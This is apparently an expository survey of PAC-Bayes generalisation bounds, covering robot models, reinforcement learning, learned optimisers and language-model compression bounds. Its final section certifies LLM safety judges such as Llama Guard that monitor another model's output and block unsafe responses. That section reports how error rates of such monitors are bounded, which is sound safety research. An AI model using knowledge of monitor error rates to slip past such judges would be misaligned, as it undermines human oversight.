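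The method assumes that the existing controller is known and keeps the system stable. The model is a copy of this controller joined in a feedback loop with a trainable stable network. If the controller is itself stable and responds in proportion to changes in its input, every model of this form is stable under the controller. Conversely, every system that the controller stabilises has a model of this form. Stability is therefore guaranteed for any network weights, and PAC-Bayes is used only to bound how well the model predicts.

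An example is one complete experiment, and the loss is the average squared prediction error, squashed to lie between 0 and 1. The bound is a disintegrated one, for a single model drawn once. With the Gibbs posterior Q_λ, it becomes

l(c) ≤ −(1/λ) ln E_{c′∼P}[ e^(−λ·l̂(c′,S)) ] + ln(1/δ)/λ + λ/(8m)

The right-hand side doesn't depend on which model the user draws. The first term is small if the prior gives enough weight to models that fit the data. The other two terms add up to √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) at the team's value of λ. For δ = 0.1, their sum is 1.07 with one experiment, 0.54 with four and 0.13 with 64, so a single experiment can't produce a useful certificate.

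The team tested the method on a simulated robot moving in a plane. They trained a model on a robot with light drag and centred the prior on that model, then collected between 1 and 64 noisy runs from a robot with heavier drag, to imitate wear. The certificate became informative with four runs, when ordinary training had overfitted the noise and reached a fit of 67.7% (100% is perfect). The PAC-Bayes model's fit stayed at about 85% for every sample size, and ordinary training overtook it once there were clearly more than eight runs.

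But the model at the centre of the prior already had a fit of 86.6% without any adaptation. The PAC-Bayes penalty kept the new data from making the model worse, but also from improving it much. A wider prior let the model adapt and improved the fit, but made the certificate vacuous. When the team instead trained the prior on half of the new data, the fit rose to about 93% with a valid certificate, though this took more runs.

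The certificate also covers a slightly different model from the one in use. Meroi and colleagues can't sample exactly from the Gibbs posterior, so they move a small set of models towards it by gradient descent and pick one at random. The bound doesn't account for the error in this approximation, although the stability guarantee still applies. A low prediction error also doesn't certify a new controller designed with the model, because that controller may drive the system into states that the experiments never reached.

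## Reinforcement learners and learned optimisers

Majumdar and colleagues ran every candidate policy in the same independent environments, so the standard proof applied. A reinforcement learner, however, usually has only the data it gathered with its own changing policy. At each step it observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. It usually aims for a high discounted return, which is the sum of its rewards with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, for some discount factor γ below 1.

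### Data from a changing policy

Data gathered this way don't meet the conditions of McAllester's proof. Successive steps of a run depend on each other, since a robot that stumbles now will probably be on the ground a moment later. The runs also depend on each other, because the results of the first run change the policy that produces the second. Finally, the average return in the sample depends on the policies that collected the data, so it is generally a biased estimate of any other policy's return.

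Martingale inequalities handle the dependence. Suppose a learner chooses among slot machines and we subtract the chosen machine's true mean from each payout. Whatever rule the learner uses, the expected difference is zero given everything that happened before. A running total of such differences is a martingale, and the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality bounds it much as Hoeffding's inequality bounds a sum of independent numbers. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* (2011) brought this approach into PAC-Bayes theory. The approach works even if the learner changes its behaviour at every step. Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, object that reinforcement learning problems don't naturally yield martingales, so someone has to construct a suitable sequence for each problem.

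Mixing-time bounds allow for the dependence and account for how quickly it fades. They suit Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one, so the user has to check that the sequence is a Markov chain. In a 2025 paper on exploration, Tasdighi and colleagues assumed that a learner's prediction errors form one, but Zitouni and colleagues give a counterexample with four states. Two of the states produce an error of 0, but the next error is always +1 after one and −1 after the other.

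Importance weights correct for using data collected by another policy, called the behaviour policy. The learner multiplies each run's return by the run's probability under the evaluated policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's unknown dynamics cancel in this ratio, leaving only the two policies' action probabilities. The weighted average is unbiased, but the weights can be very large. If the evaluated policy gives every action in a 500-step run 1% more probability than the behaviour policy did, the weight is 1.01^500, or about 145.

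### Early bounds and long horizons

Mahdi Milani Fard and Joelle Pineau introduced PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning in 2010. Their bounds covered finite state spaces and used a prior over either models of the environment or value functions, which predict the return from each state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes the main use of these bounds as model selection, where they help a learner decide whether to trust a Bayesian posterior or the data alone. In *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2012), Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári extended the approach to continuous states and dependent data. They note that the 2010 bounds were mostly useful when the sampled transitions were spread uniformly over the state space.

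The extended bound works through the Bellman error. A correct value function assigns each state the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, and the Bellman error is the amount by which a candidate violates this equation. The learner can estimate it from single transitions. In outline, the bound is

average squared value error ≤ ( observed squared Bellman error + allowance − noise ) / (1 − γ)²

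The noise term removes the part of the observed error that comes from random rewards and transitions. Dividing by (1 − γ)² is necessary because a candidate with a small Bellman error can have a large value error. For example, if a candidate overestimates every state's value by 10 and γ is 0.99, its Bellman error is only 0.1.

This division makes the bound vacuous at long horizons. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the allowance's contribution by 100. The allowance shrinks as one over the square root of the number of transitions, so offsetting this increase takes 10,000 times as many transitions.

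A loose bound can still rank candidates. Fard and colleagues tested theirs with γ = 0.9 on mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to get up a hill. They centred the prior on a value function learned in the original task, then collected 100 runs of five steps in a new task. They used the bound to choose how much weight to give the prior. The errors below are averages over 100 repetitions.

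| Method | Similar task | Task with different rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 2.35 | 0.03 |
| Standard Bayesian estimate | 1.03 | 2.38 |
| Minimising the PAC-Bayes bound | 1.03 | 0.07 |

In the similar task, the bound always selected the full Bayesian estimate. In the other task, it gave the prior only 6% of its usual weight, which avoided nearly all the damage from a misleading prior. *PAC-Bayesian Analysis of Martingales and Multiarmed Bandits* points out that the 2010 analysis left out exploration, the choice of which data to gather next.

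### A bound with a mixing time

Zitouni and colleagues avoid the Bellman error by bounding the return directly. The sample S consists of m runs of n steps each, R is the largest possible reward, and the loss is minus the discounted return. Their Theorem 3.3 gives, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors Q over policies simultaneously,

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + R·√( τ · (1 − γ^(2n))/(1 − γ²) · (D(Q‖P) + ln(√2/δ)) / m )

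Here l̂(Q,S) uses importance-weighted returns. Reversing the signs turns the theorem into a lower limit on the expected return.

The proof resembles McAllester's but uses an inequality by Paulin in place of Hoeffding's. Paulin's inequality limits how far a function of a Markov chain can deviate from its mean when no single step has much effect. Here, changing the reward at step h of one run changes the average return by at most γ^(h−1)R/m, and summing the squares of these limits gives the fraction with γ. The mean of the exponential of the suitably scaled squared gap is then at most √2, instead of McAllester's 4m, so the bound has no logarithm of m.

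The factor τ allows for dependence between steps. Let t(ε) be the number of steps after which the chain's distributions from any two starting states differ by at most ε in the probability of any event. Then

τ = the smallest value of t(ε)·( (2 − ε)/(1 − ε) )² over ε from 0 up to 1

The squared fraction is at least 4, so τ is at least 4 even if the steps are independent. Zitouni and colleagues also informally describe τ as the mixing time, which can mislead a user into entering a number at least four times too small.

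In their experiments γ is 0.99, δ is 0.1 and each certificate draws on up to 100 runs of 500 steps. If R is 1, no return can exceed 99.3. For a divergence of 20 nats and all 100 runs, the theorem subtracts these amounts from the estimated return:

| τ | Allowance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 33.7 |
| 1,000 | 106.7 |
| 2,000 | 150.9 |

Treating each run as a single example, as in the robot experiments, gives an allowance of 35.3 without using a mixing time, provided the runs are independent and have weights of at most 1. The mixing-time bound is tighter only when τ is below about 110.

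### Why the weights break the theorem

The return of one run is a sum of rewards, so a change at the last step normally has little effect. With γ = 0.99, the proof limits the effect of the 500th step to 0.0066R before averaging over runs. But an importance weight multiplies the whole return. If the last action changes to one the evaluated policy almost never takes, the weight and the weighted return both fall to nearly zero. Zitouni and colleagues assume that weighted rewards stay between 0 and R, which doesn't prevent this.

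A small example shows that the theorem can fail. Every reward is R/2, and the behaviour policy chooses the last action by tossing a coin. The evaluated policy always chooses heads, so each run has weight 2 or 0, and the weighted rewards are R or 0. The steps are independent, so τ = 4. With 100 runs and the prior concentrated on this policy, the bound fails on about 31% of samples, although δ = 0.1 allows at most 10%.

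The remedy is to treat each weighted run as one number, which the learner can keep bounded by clipping every weight at a fixed limit M. Clipping biases the estimate, but if returns can't be negative, it can only lower the estimated return, so a lower bound on the clipped return is also a lower bound on the true one. The allowance is then M times the single-run figure, or 35.3 for M = 1 in the example.

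The experiments rescale the logarithms of the weights to a standard spread and then make the weights sum to 1, rather than using plain clipping. Zitouni and colleagues consider this conservative because no weight exceeds 1, but a conservative weight must not exceed the true ratio. If 100 runs all have true ratios near 0.001, which can happen when rare runs carry most of the weight, their average normalised weight is still 0.01. The argument also requires non-negative returns, but HalfCheetah subtracts a penalty for control effort, so its rewards can be negative. Adding a constant to every reward would fix the negative returns.

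### PB-SAC

The team built the bound into Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a widely used method that trains a policy network, the actor, alongside critic networks that predict returns. Their version, PB-SAC, trains mostly like ordinary SAC. Its posterior is a normal distribution over the actor's weights, centred on the current actor. To explore, it often draws several policies from the posterior and takes the action the critics rate highest.

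Every 20,000 steps, PB-SAC collects 100 new runs with the current policy, estimates τ and splits the runs in two. It adjusts the posterior on the first part, using a trade-off parameter to remove the square root, much as Thiemann and colleagues did. It estimates the gradient from sampled policies, and the update makes those with high weighted returns more likely. It then computes the certificate on the second part.

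Each update shifts the actor, which leaves the critics poorly matched to it. PB-SAC therefore temporarily freezes the actor and retrains the critics on 256 policies drawn from the posterior. Without this step, performance dropped after each update and recovered only gradually.

Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC for a million steps on four simulated locomotion tasks and report the certificates as curves. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, the lower bound on the return became informative within 100,000 steps. It loosened while performance fluctuated between 100,000 and 200,000 steps, then tightened again. The certificates for Hopper, Walker2d and the four-legged Ant followed a similar pattern. PB-SAC's returns were competitive with SAC's on all four tasks. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC finished ahead of both SAC and Tasdighi and colleagues' exploration method.

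These comparisons are evidence that PB-SAC is a good learning method. The certificate curves are weaker evidence, because the theorem behind them doesn't cover weighted returns.

### The assumptions in training

A fixed behaviour policy is the easiest assumption to satisfy. SAC's replay buffer mixes transitions from thousands of successive policies, but PB-SAC computes its certificates from complete new runs, all collected with one policy. However, each certificate describes the posterior at one moment, and ordinary training soon resumes and changes the actor. A million steps produce 50 certificates, each with a failure probability of 0.1. Making all 50 hold together with the same overall failure probability adds ln 50 ≈ 3.9 nats to the bound's numerator.

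The mixing time τ is finite for runs of fixed length that start afresh, because nothing carries over from one run to the next. For runs of 500 steps, τ is at most 2,000. The table shows that this upper limit is too large to be useful here, so the learner needs evidence that τ is much smaller.

PB-SAC estimates τ from how quickly successive rewards become uncorrelated, cross-checks the estimate against features of the state and keeps the largest value so far. This can badly underestimate τ. Suppose a robot either gets up or stays on its back for the whole run, depending on its first few steps. Within each run, the rewards may fluctuate like independent noise around a steady level, even though the state still depends on how the run began. Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating τ makes the certificate overconfident. They also note that estimators computed entirely from data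 currently require a finite state space or a specific parametric form.

When they fixed τ at values from 1 to 1,000 on HalfCheetah, the larger values loosened the certificates, which they still judged meaningful. With τ = 1,000 and 100 runs, however, the bound is vacuous for any divergence above 17 nats. The actor has more than 65,000 weights, and moving each by a tenth of a prior standard deviation would add over 300 nats. PB-SAC keeps the divergence manageable by repeatedly moving the prior most of the way to the current posterior.

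Moving the prior is legitimate because the prior doesn't depend on the runs that the certificate uses. The posterior doesn't depend on them either, since PB-SAC has already finished adjusting it, so the user could set P equal to Q and make the divergence zero. An even simpler option is to draw policies from Q, run them and apply Hoeffding's inequality to their returns. With 100 runs, this gives an allowance of 10.7 without importance weights or a mixing time.

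### Optimisers as predictors

An optimisation algorithm also produces a trajectory, the sequence of trial solutions it generates on the way to a minimum. Classical theory guarantees convergence for every problem in a broad class, which often requires a conservative algorithm. In learning to optimise, developers train the algorithm on examples of the problems it will face, such as removing blur from a particular kind of image. A learned algorithm can be much faster on similar problems but can fail completely on others.

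Ochs and Sucker (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms*, argue that an algorithm's performance is a statistical quantity that depends on how often each problem occurs. They use an example like the following. Suppose 99% of problems are parabolas with curvature 1 and the rest have curvature 100. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 solves the common problems in one step, but on the rare ones it multiplies the error by 99 at every step. The best step size for the worst case, 2/101, converges on all of them but needs 346 steps to reduce the error a thousandfold.

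A common safeguard restricts each update so that classical convergence proofs still apply, but this also limits the gain in speed. Michael Sucker and Peter Ochs instead use PAC-Bayes bounds. Here, each example is a whole optimisation problem, and a model c is a setting of the algorithm's adjustable parameters. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms* (Sucker and Ochs, 2022), these parameters are the step size and momentum of the heavy-ball method, which adds part of the previous step to each new one. In later papers, they are the weights of a neural network that computes the update.

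A random problem, a starting point and any internal noise together give each setting c a probability distribution over trajectories. Ochs and Sucker prove that this distribution exists even for infinitely long trajectories. Any measurable number computed from a problem and its trajectory can then serve as the loss. If it lies between 0 and B, their bound for a λ fixed in advance is

l(Q) ≤ l̂(Q,S) + ( D(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λB²/(2m)

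As with the robots' environments, only the m problems must be independent.

One such number is the stopping time, the number of iterations until the algorithm meets a chosen criterion, capped at a maximum budget. Another is the contraction factor, the average proportion of the error that remains after each iteration. A factor of 0.9 shrinks the error about 38,000-fold in 100 iterations. With a budget of 500 iterations, 1,000 problems, a divergence of 5 nats and δ = 0.05, the bound adds 63 iterations to the average stopping time at the best λ. Using Hoeffding's inequality to get λB²/(8m) in the last term would halve this addition.

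Ochs and Sucker use Catoni's tighter bound for a property that a run either has or lacks, such as finishing within 200 iterations. The loss is 1 if the run lacks the property and 0 otherwise.

### Training the algorithm

Sucker, Fadili and Ochs (2024) turn these bounds into a training procedure in *Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees*. They first train a neural optimiser to imitate a standard method such as gradient descent, so that it doesn't diverge immediately. They then train it to reduce the ratio of each loss to the previous one. Minimising the sum of the losses instead would favour fast early progress over progress in later iterations, where the losses are often orders of magnitude smaller. They also vary the length of training runs at random, which helps the optimiser keep working beyond the number of iterations used in training.

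Next, noisy gradient descent collects a finite list of good parameter settings, which become the prior. During this stage, the procedure rejects settings whose estimated probability of meeting a convergence requirement falls outside a user-chosen range. A less demanding range permits faster but less reliable algorithms.

A separate set of problems determines the posterior. Because the list is finite, finding the best Gibbs distribution takes only a one-dimensional search over the trade-off parameter, as in the first paper.

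### Certifying that a run converges

No one can observe convergence directly, because it depends on infinitely many future iterations. Sucker and Ochs (2024), in *A Generalization Result for Convergence in Learning-to-Optimize*, get round this by certifying other properties that imply it. They rely on a 2013 theorem by Attouch and colleagues, which requires a trajectory to stay bounded and to satisfy two conditions at every step, for some positive numbers a and b:

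1. The loss falls by at least a times the squared length of the step.
2. The gradient at the new point is at most b times the length of the step.

The second condition stops the algorithm from taking ever smaller steps while the slope is still steep. Without it, an algorithm minimising the loss z² could follow the trajectory 2, 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on. The loss falls at every step and the first condition is satisfied, but the trajectory approaches 1 instead of the minimum at 0.

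If the loss is also continuous and has the Kurdyka–Łojasiewicz property, the trajectory converges to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. For losses with kinks, a generalised gradient replaces the ordinary one. The property rules out certain pathological kinds of flatness, and most functions used in practice have it. It is unrelated to the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Every trajectory that meets the conditions converges, so a random trajectory is at least as likely to converge as to meet them. Sucker and Ochs prove that each of these events has a well-defined probability, which takes some work for infinite sequences. They then apply Catoni's bound, with a loss of 1 for a trajectory that violates a condition. This gives an upper limit on the probability of a violation, and one minus that limit is a lower limit on the probability of convergence.

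Suppose that 50 of 1,000 training runs violate a condition. With a divergence of 5 nats, δ = 0.05 and a trade-off parameter fixed in advance at 534, a new run converges with probability at least 0.918. The argument uses an estimate of how often the algorithm meets the conditions, so it does not require the algorithm to meet them on every problem.

Their first experiment used quadratic problems with 200 variables. The learned algorithm was much faster than the heavy-ball method tuned for the worst case, and the certificate guaranteed convergence on about 75% of problems. A substantially higher share of runs actually reached a loss below 10^(−16). In the second experiment, the algorithm trained small neural networks with 351 weights to fit noisy curves. It lowered the loss faster than Adam, a standard optimiser whose step size the team had chosen from 100 values. The certificate was about 92%.

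These percentages rely on the first few hundred iterations to show whether a run meets the theorem's conditions. Sucker and Ochs checked 500 iterations in the first experiment, and they acknowledge that a finite check only approximates the theorem. The approximation is looser than that suggests, because in the first experiment they set b to the largest gradient in the run divided by the shortest step, so the second condition could not fail. The first condition is also easy to meet in a finite run, since a suitable a exists whenever every step lowers the loss. The trajectory that approaches 1 would pass. The data therefore support only a guarantee that the loss keeps falling for 500 iterations. Fixing a and b in advance would make the check more demanding.

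Another option is to certify an observable result, such as a small gradient at the end of the run. Sucker and Ochs object that a small gradient doesn't guarantee that a critical point is near, and that for losses with kinks, the gradient may not indicate the distance at all. For example, the slope of the loss |z| has magnitude 1 everywhere except at the minimum.

### Stopping times and contraction factors in practice

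Ochs and Sucker certify observable results of this kind in five experiments. The algorithm stops when, for example, the gradient or the loss falls below a threshold.

| Problem | Variables | Bound on stopping time | Bound on contraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic functions | 200 | reasonably accurate | loose but informative |
| Restoring blurred, noisy images | 30,000 | reasonably accurate | vacuous |
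| Sparse regression (LASSO) | 70 | reasonably accurate | reasonably accurate |
| Training a small neural network | 351 | informative | informative |
| The same, with random batches of 5 examples | 351 | informative | vacuous |

On the quadratic problems, the average stopping time was below 300 iterations, with a budget of 500, and the average contraction factor was about 0.9. Most of the sparse regression problems needed at most about 200 iterations. A substantial share of the neural-network problems did not meet the stopping criterion within the budget.

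The contraction bounds have less room for error. An allowance of 10% of the range raises an average stopping time of 250 to 300, which is still useful, but it raises a contraction factor of 0.93 to 1.03, which no longer shows any progress.

An average can also be a poor guide to how an algorithm performs on typical problems. In the quadratic, sparse regression and random-batch experiments, a few difficult problems pulled the mean stopping time well above the median. A user who cares about typical problems could instead certify the probability of finishing within a chosen number of iterations.

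After computing the posterior, Ochs and Sucker use only the setting with the most weight, but the certificate covers the average over all settings. Because the prior is finite, this is easy to fix by putting all of the posterior's weight on the chosen setting. If the prior weights 100 settings equally, the divergence is then only 4.6 nats.

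## Language models and the judges that monitor them

The networks that Dziugaite and Roy certified had at most about 2.4 million weights. Language models have billions, and people who deploy one want a guarantee for that model rather than for a noisy version redrawn for every answer. Most researchers in this area have therefore returned to the oldest kind of bound in the subject, which grows with the description length of a single model, and have tried to shorten that description.

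### Charging by the bit

A compression bound is an Occam bound in PAC-Bayes notation. The user fixes a decoder, a program that turns strings of bits into models, and gives a model c with a code of |c| bits a prior weight proportional to 2^(−|c|). The posterior puts all its weight on the one compressed model that the user will deploy, so the certificate needs no derandomisation and the KL term is at most the code length in nats:

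D(Q‖P) = ln 1/P(c) ≤ |c| ln 2

Papers on language models usually call P the Solomonoff prior, after Ray Solomonoff. In its original form, |c| is the length of the shortest program that outputs c, a length that no algorithm can compute in general. A certificate can instead use the size of a real compressed file, which is a safe upper limit because any working code is at least as long as the shortest one.

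The contents of the decoder don't count toward the code length. The decoder can include the architecture, the procedure for rebuilding the weights and even a pretrained base model with billions of parameters, in which case the code only has to describe what fine-tuning changed. But the decoder must not depend on the sample. If the base model's developers trained it on the examples that a certificate uses, the prior depends on those examples and the guarantee is invalid. This is hard to rule out with public datasets.

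### From documents to tokens

Wenda Zhou and colleagues applied compression bounds to ImageNet-scale image classifiers in 2018, and Sanae Lotfi and colleagues developed the approach further in 2022 with a version of the Solomonoff prior. Text raises two new difficulties. A language model predicts one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the tokens in a document are not independent. The usual loss, −ln of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, is also unbounded.

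Lotfi and colleagues published the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models in 2024. They treated each document as one example and kept the loss bounded by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing. But modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, point out that the bound required compressing the model by a factor of more than 100, which severely hurt its performance.

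In a second 2024 paper, Lotfi and colleagues treated each token as an example. The expected loss on a token is its average loss when the preceding text is held fixed and only that token is redrawn from the true distribution of text. The observed loss minus this expected loss behaves like the payouts in the slot-machine example, so a martingale inequality applies. This raises m from the number of documents to the number of tokens, but the bound only limits the expected loss on the next token after passages in the training data. It doesn't directly limit the loss on new documents.

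Finzi and colleagues tightened the token-level bound with an inequality that takes account of how much the losses vary. For a compressed and smoothed version of the model, it gives

expected loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

C = ( |c| ln 2 + ln(k/δ) ) / m

Here m is the number of training tokens, V is the vocabulary size, and Σ measures the variation in the losses. The constant k comes from optimising over a grid of k values. The training loss is that of the original model, and the quantisation gap is the increase in that loss from storing the weights at low precision. The term √(2C) is the penalty for smoothing.

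They studied models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget. At 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000, they estimate that the bound's extra terms add about 1.8 nats to a training loss of about 2 nats. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of 13.5%, as a geometric average. The resulting bound of about 3.8 nats corresponds to 2.2%, which is far above the 0.002% from uniform guessing, so the bound is not vacuous, but far below the model's actual performance.

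Finzi and colleagues then computed the bound for the Pythia models at 4 bits per parameter, leaving out the largest, the 12-billion-parameter model, because it did not quantise properly. The bound fell as the models grew because the training loss, the variation and the quantisation gap improved. The largest of the added terms, C ln V, hardly changed, because C is essentially the same for every model when the numbers of bits and tokens per parameter are fixed.

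### Coding what the model learned

To make C fall, the code has to grow more slowly than the number of parameters. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, achieve this by describing how a model was trained instead of listing its weights. Their method uses two models, a student, which is the model they certify, and a teacher, which learns from real text. Each training step works as follows:

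1. The student generates a long list of candidate batches of text, using a random seed that the decoder also has.
2. The encoder compares the two models' probabilities and picks one candidate, by a rule that makes the chosen batch a random draw from the teacher's distribution.
3. It writes down only the candidate's position in the list.
4. The student trains on that batch.

The decoder can repeat every step from the seed and the list of positions, without the teacher or the real text. Encoding each position takes about as many bits as the KL divergence of the teacher's distribution from the student's, plus a small overhead. When the two models agree, almost any candidate is suitable, and its position takes only a few bits. The total length depends on how much the student had to learn from the teacher. An older method, prequential coding, encodes the training text itself, so its total also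 includes the bits needed to encode every unpredictable word.

Nobody could run this encoder at full scale, because the number of candidates doubles with every bit of divergence. A batch with a divergence of 30 bits needs about a billion candidates. Qiu and colleagues instead draw batches directly from the teacher, which gives the student the same distribution, and add up the estimated divergences. This is enough for a bound, which only requires that a short code exists. They also show that the real code length would stay close to this sum, within about 1% for a model with 100 million parameters. The published bounds leave out the overhead and the fluctuation, which are tiny for large batches.

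For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code comes to about 1 bit per parameter. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, reducing the code from 4 bits per parameter to 1 lowers C ln V + √(2C) from 2.03 to 0.64 nats. The team tested models with up to a billion parameters on web text. Their bounds were better than those from a hypothetical 4-bit compressor that loses no accuracy, so they also beat the earlier record, which used a real 4-bit compressor.

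In a second test, the models predicted text one character at a time from a set of 96 characters. All were trained on two billion characters of text. As model size increased from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters, the bound fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats per character, compared with 4.56 for uniform guessing. When the amount of training text instead increased with model size, the certified gap for the largest model was 0.26 nats.

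In these papers, "generalises better with scale" means only that the upper limit on the gap between training loss and expected loss falls as text and parameters grow in proportion. It falls because the code length per parameter falls roughly as a power law. The actual gap may be tiny at every size, and Finzi and colleagues note that it usually is. The prediction that this limit shrinks to zero extrapolates a curve fitted to five models. The guarantee covers only the student's next-token loss, which is a poor guide to whether a model's answers are correct or safe.

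Code length captures something that parameter count misses, since larger models needed shorter codes than smaller ones to reach the same loss. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but the bound was best after about one pass because each further pass added more to the bound through code length than it removed through training loss.

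### Rewards that a program can check

After pretraining, developers often improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model answers a prompt, and a program checks the answer, for example by running unit tests on generated code. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) certifies the accuracy of such a model on new prompts.

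Both the prompt and the model's choice of tokens are random. The token choices are harder to handle because their distribution changes with the model. Zhu and colleagues use the Gumbel-max trick to separate this randomness from the model. At each step, they draw one noise value for every token in the vocabulary from a fixed distribution, add it to the model's score for that token and output the token with the highest total. This produces exactly the usual token probabilities. The answer is then a deterministic function of the prompt, the noise and the model, and the noise plays the same role as sensor noise in the robot experiments.

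With m training prompts, n answers to each and rewards of 0 or 1, the bound is

true accuracy ≥ observed accuracy − (1 + 1/√n)·√( (|c| ln 2 + 2 ln |c| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

The team measured accuracy on 4,096 randomly chosen training prompts with 64 answers each, which lowers the bound by about another 0.022.

The base model, Qwen3.5-4B, has about four billion parameters and is treated as part of the decoder, so it doesn't add to the code length. The team first trained a teacher by reinforcement learning with a conventional adaptor, a set of extra weights added to the frozen base model. They then trained a student, whose adaptor has only 3,984 adjustable numbers, to imitate the teacher, and rounded each number to one of five values. The teacher can be any size because the bound's complexity term counts only the student's code. Training the small adaptor directly by reinforcement learning gave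 bounds about 15% lower on average.

| Task | Training prompts | Code length (bits) | Allowance at δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 0.109 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 0.077 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 0.083 |
| Database queries (Text-to-SQL) | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 0.060 |

The allowances come from putting the published code lengths into the formula. They agree with the team's summary that the bounds were 6 to 11 percentage points below the students' measured accuracy. The bounds were 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy, so they certify that some of what the students learned in training carries over to new prompts.

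The largest gain was on database queries, where the base model scored only 0.04. Some of the gain may come from the model learning to put its answer in the required tags, since an answer without them counts as wrong. For this task, Zhu and colleagues also report a bound of 0.56 using the training reward, which is −1, 0 or 1. That bound is 0.08 below the student's score, but a reward with twice the range doubles the allowance to about 0.12, so the bound should be about 0.52.

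The certificate for database queries also depends on where new queries come from. The 2.5 million queries concern 16,583 databases, and the allowance of 0.060 is right for a new query drawn from the same pool. A query to a company's own database is more like the robot's task in a building with an unfamiliar floor plan. If each database counted as a single example, the allowance would be about 0.48.

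### Certifying a safety judge

Developers also use language models as judges that read another model's output and decide whether it is safe. The system can then block the response or pass it to a person. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard are two widely used families of judges. In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tune five of these models, with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and certify the resulting judges.

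Each example here consists of a prompt, a response and a label from human annotators. The prompt comes from a distribution of users' requests, and the response comes from a fixed generator, meaning the monitored model together with its system prompt and sampling settings. The true risk l(c) is the probability that judge c disagrees with the label on a new prompt-response pair. Lamb and colleagues also certify the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the label (0 or 1), because many systems act only when that probability passes a threshold.

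The guard model is part of the decoder, so the code describes only the adaptor. A standard adaptor, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix. On the largest benchmark, describing this adaptor takes between 0.8 and 28 million bits. LoRA-XS cuts this to a few thousand bits by training only a small square matrix for each weight matrix. TinyLoRA trains only a handful of numbers, each of which multiplies a fixed random matrix.

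At that size, the weights no longer take up most of the bits. In the smallest version for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, each of the 32 layers has one number stored with 2 bits, for a total of 64 bits. But each layer also needs a 16-bit scale factor to turn its 2-bit code back into a real number, and the scale factors add 512 bits in total. The team's variant, LoRA-GT, uses one scale factor for the whole model, which reduces the total from 576 bits to 80.

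### What 80 bits cost

The file starts with the length of the code so that the decoder can find where the code ends. Lamb and colleagues write this length in Elias delta coding, which takes 11 bits for a length of 80. The total is then 91 bits, so the divergence is at most 91 ln 2 ≈ 63 nats.

Suppose the judge disagrees with 10% of the labels on 792 examples, and δ = 0.05. The team uses the version of Catoni's bound that holds for all β at once, which is equivalent to the kl inverse except for a slightly different logarithmic term, here 6.7 nats. The budget is (63.1 + 6.7)/792 ≈ 0.088, and the certificate is 0.269. With a separate scale factor for each layer, the certificate would be 0.588, which is higher than the 0.5 error rate expected from tossing a coin.

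A simpler code would give a still better certificate. A 2-bit number in this scheme takes only three values: −1, 0 or 1 times the scale factor. There are 3^32 possible settings of the layers and 2^16 possible scale factors, so a uniform prior over all combinations gives each one a code length of 46 nats and needs no length field. With the kl version of the Occam bound, the certificate would be 0.237.

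The example also shows when stronger compression is worthwhile. Near these values, one percentage point of training error has the same effect on the certificate as about 14 bits of code. On a benchmark with 300,567 examples and a training error of 16%, one point is equivalent to about 280 bits. Storing the 32 numbers at 4 bits instead of 2 adds 64 bits, so to improve the certificate it must lower training error by nearly five points in the first case but only about a quarter of a point in the second. Lamb and colleagues likewise found that, on average, 2 bits gave better certificates on the two small benchmarks and 4 bits on the two large ones.

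### Five judges on four benchmarks

The team fine-tuned each judge on each benchmark and computed certificates for both losses, 40 cases in all. LoRA-GT's certificate was the tightest in every case, and ordinary LoRA's was vacuous in every case. Even with 300,567 examples, LoRA's shortest description takes about 1.9 nats per example, which would certify an error rate no better than about 0.93.

The ranges below are for error rates across the five judges, after compression.

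| Benchmark | Examples | Source of the responses | LoRA-GT certificate | LoRA-GT test error | LoRA test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | ten open-weight models | 0.360–0.395 | 0.143–0.204 | 0.087–0.112 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | none (prompts only) | 0.258–0.305 | 0.134–0.202 | 0.080–0.116 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | Mistral-7B | 0.178–0.322 | 0.139–0.282 | 0.106–0.118 |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | Alpaca-7B | 0.169–0.226 | 0.162–0.213 | 0.140–0.146 |

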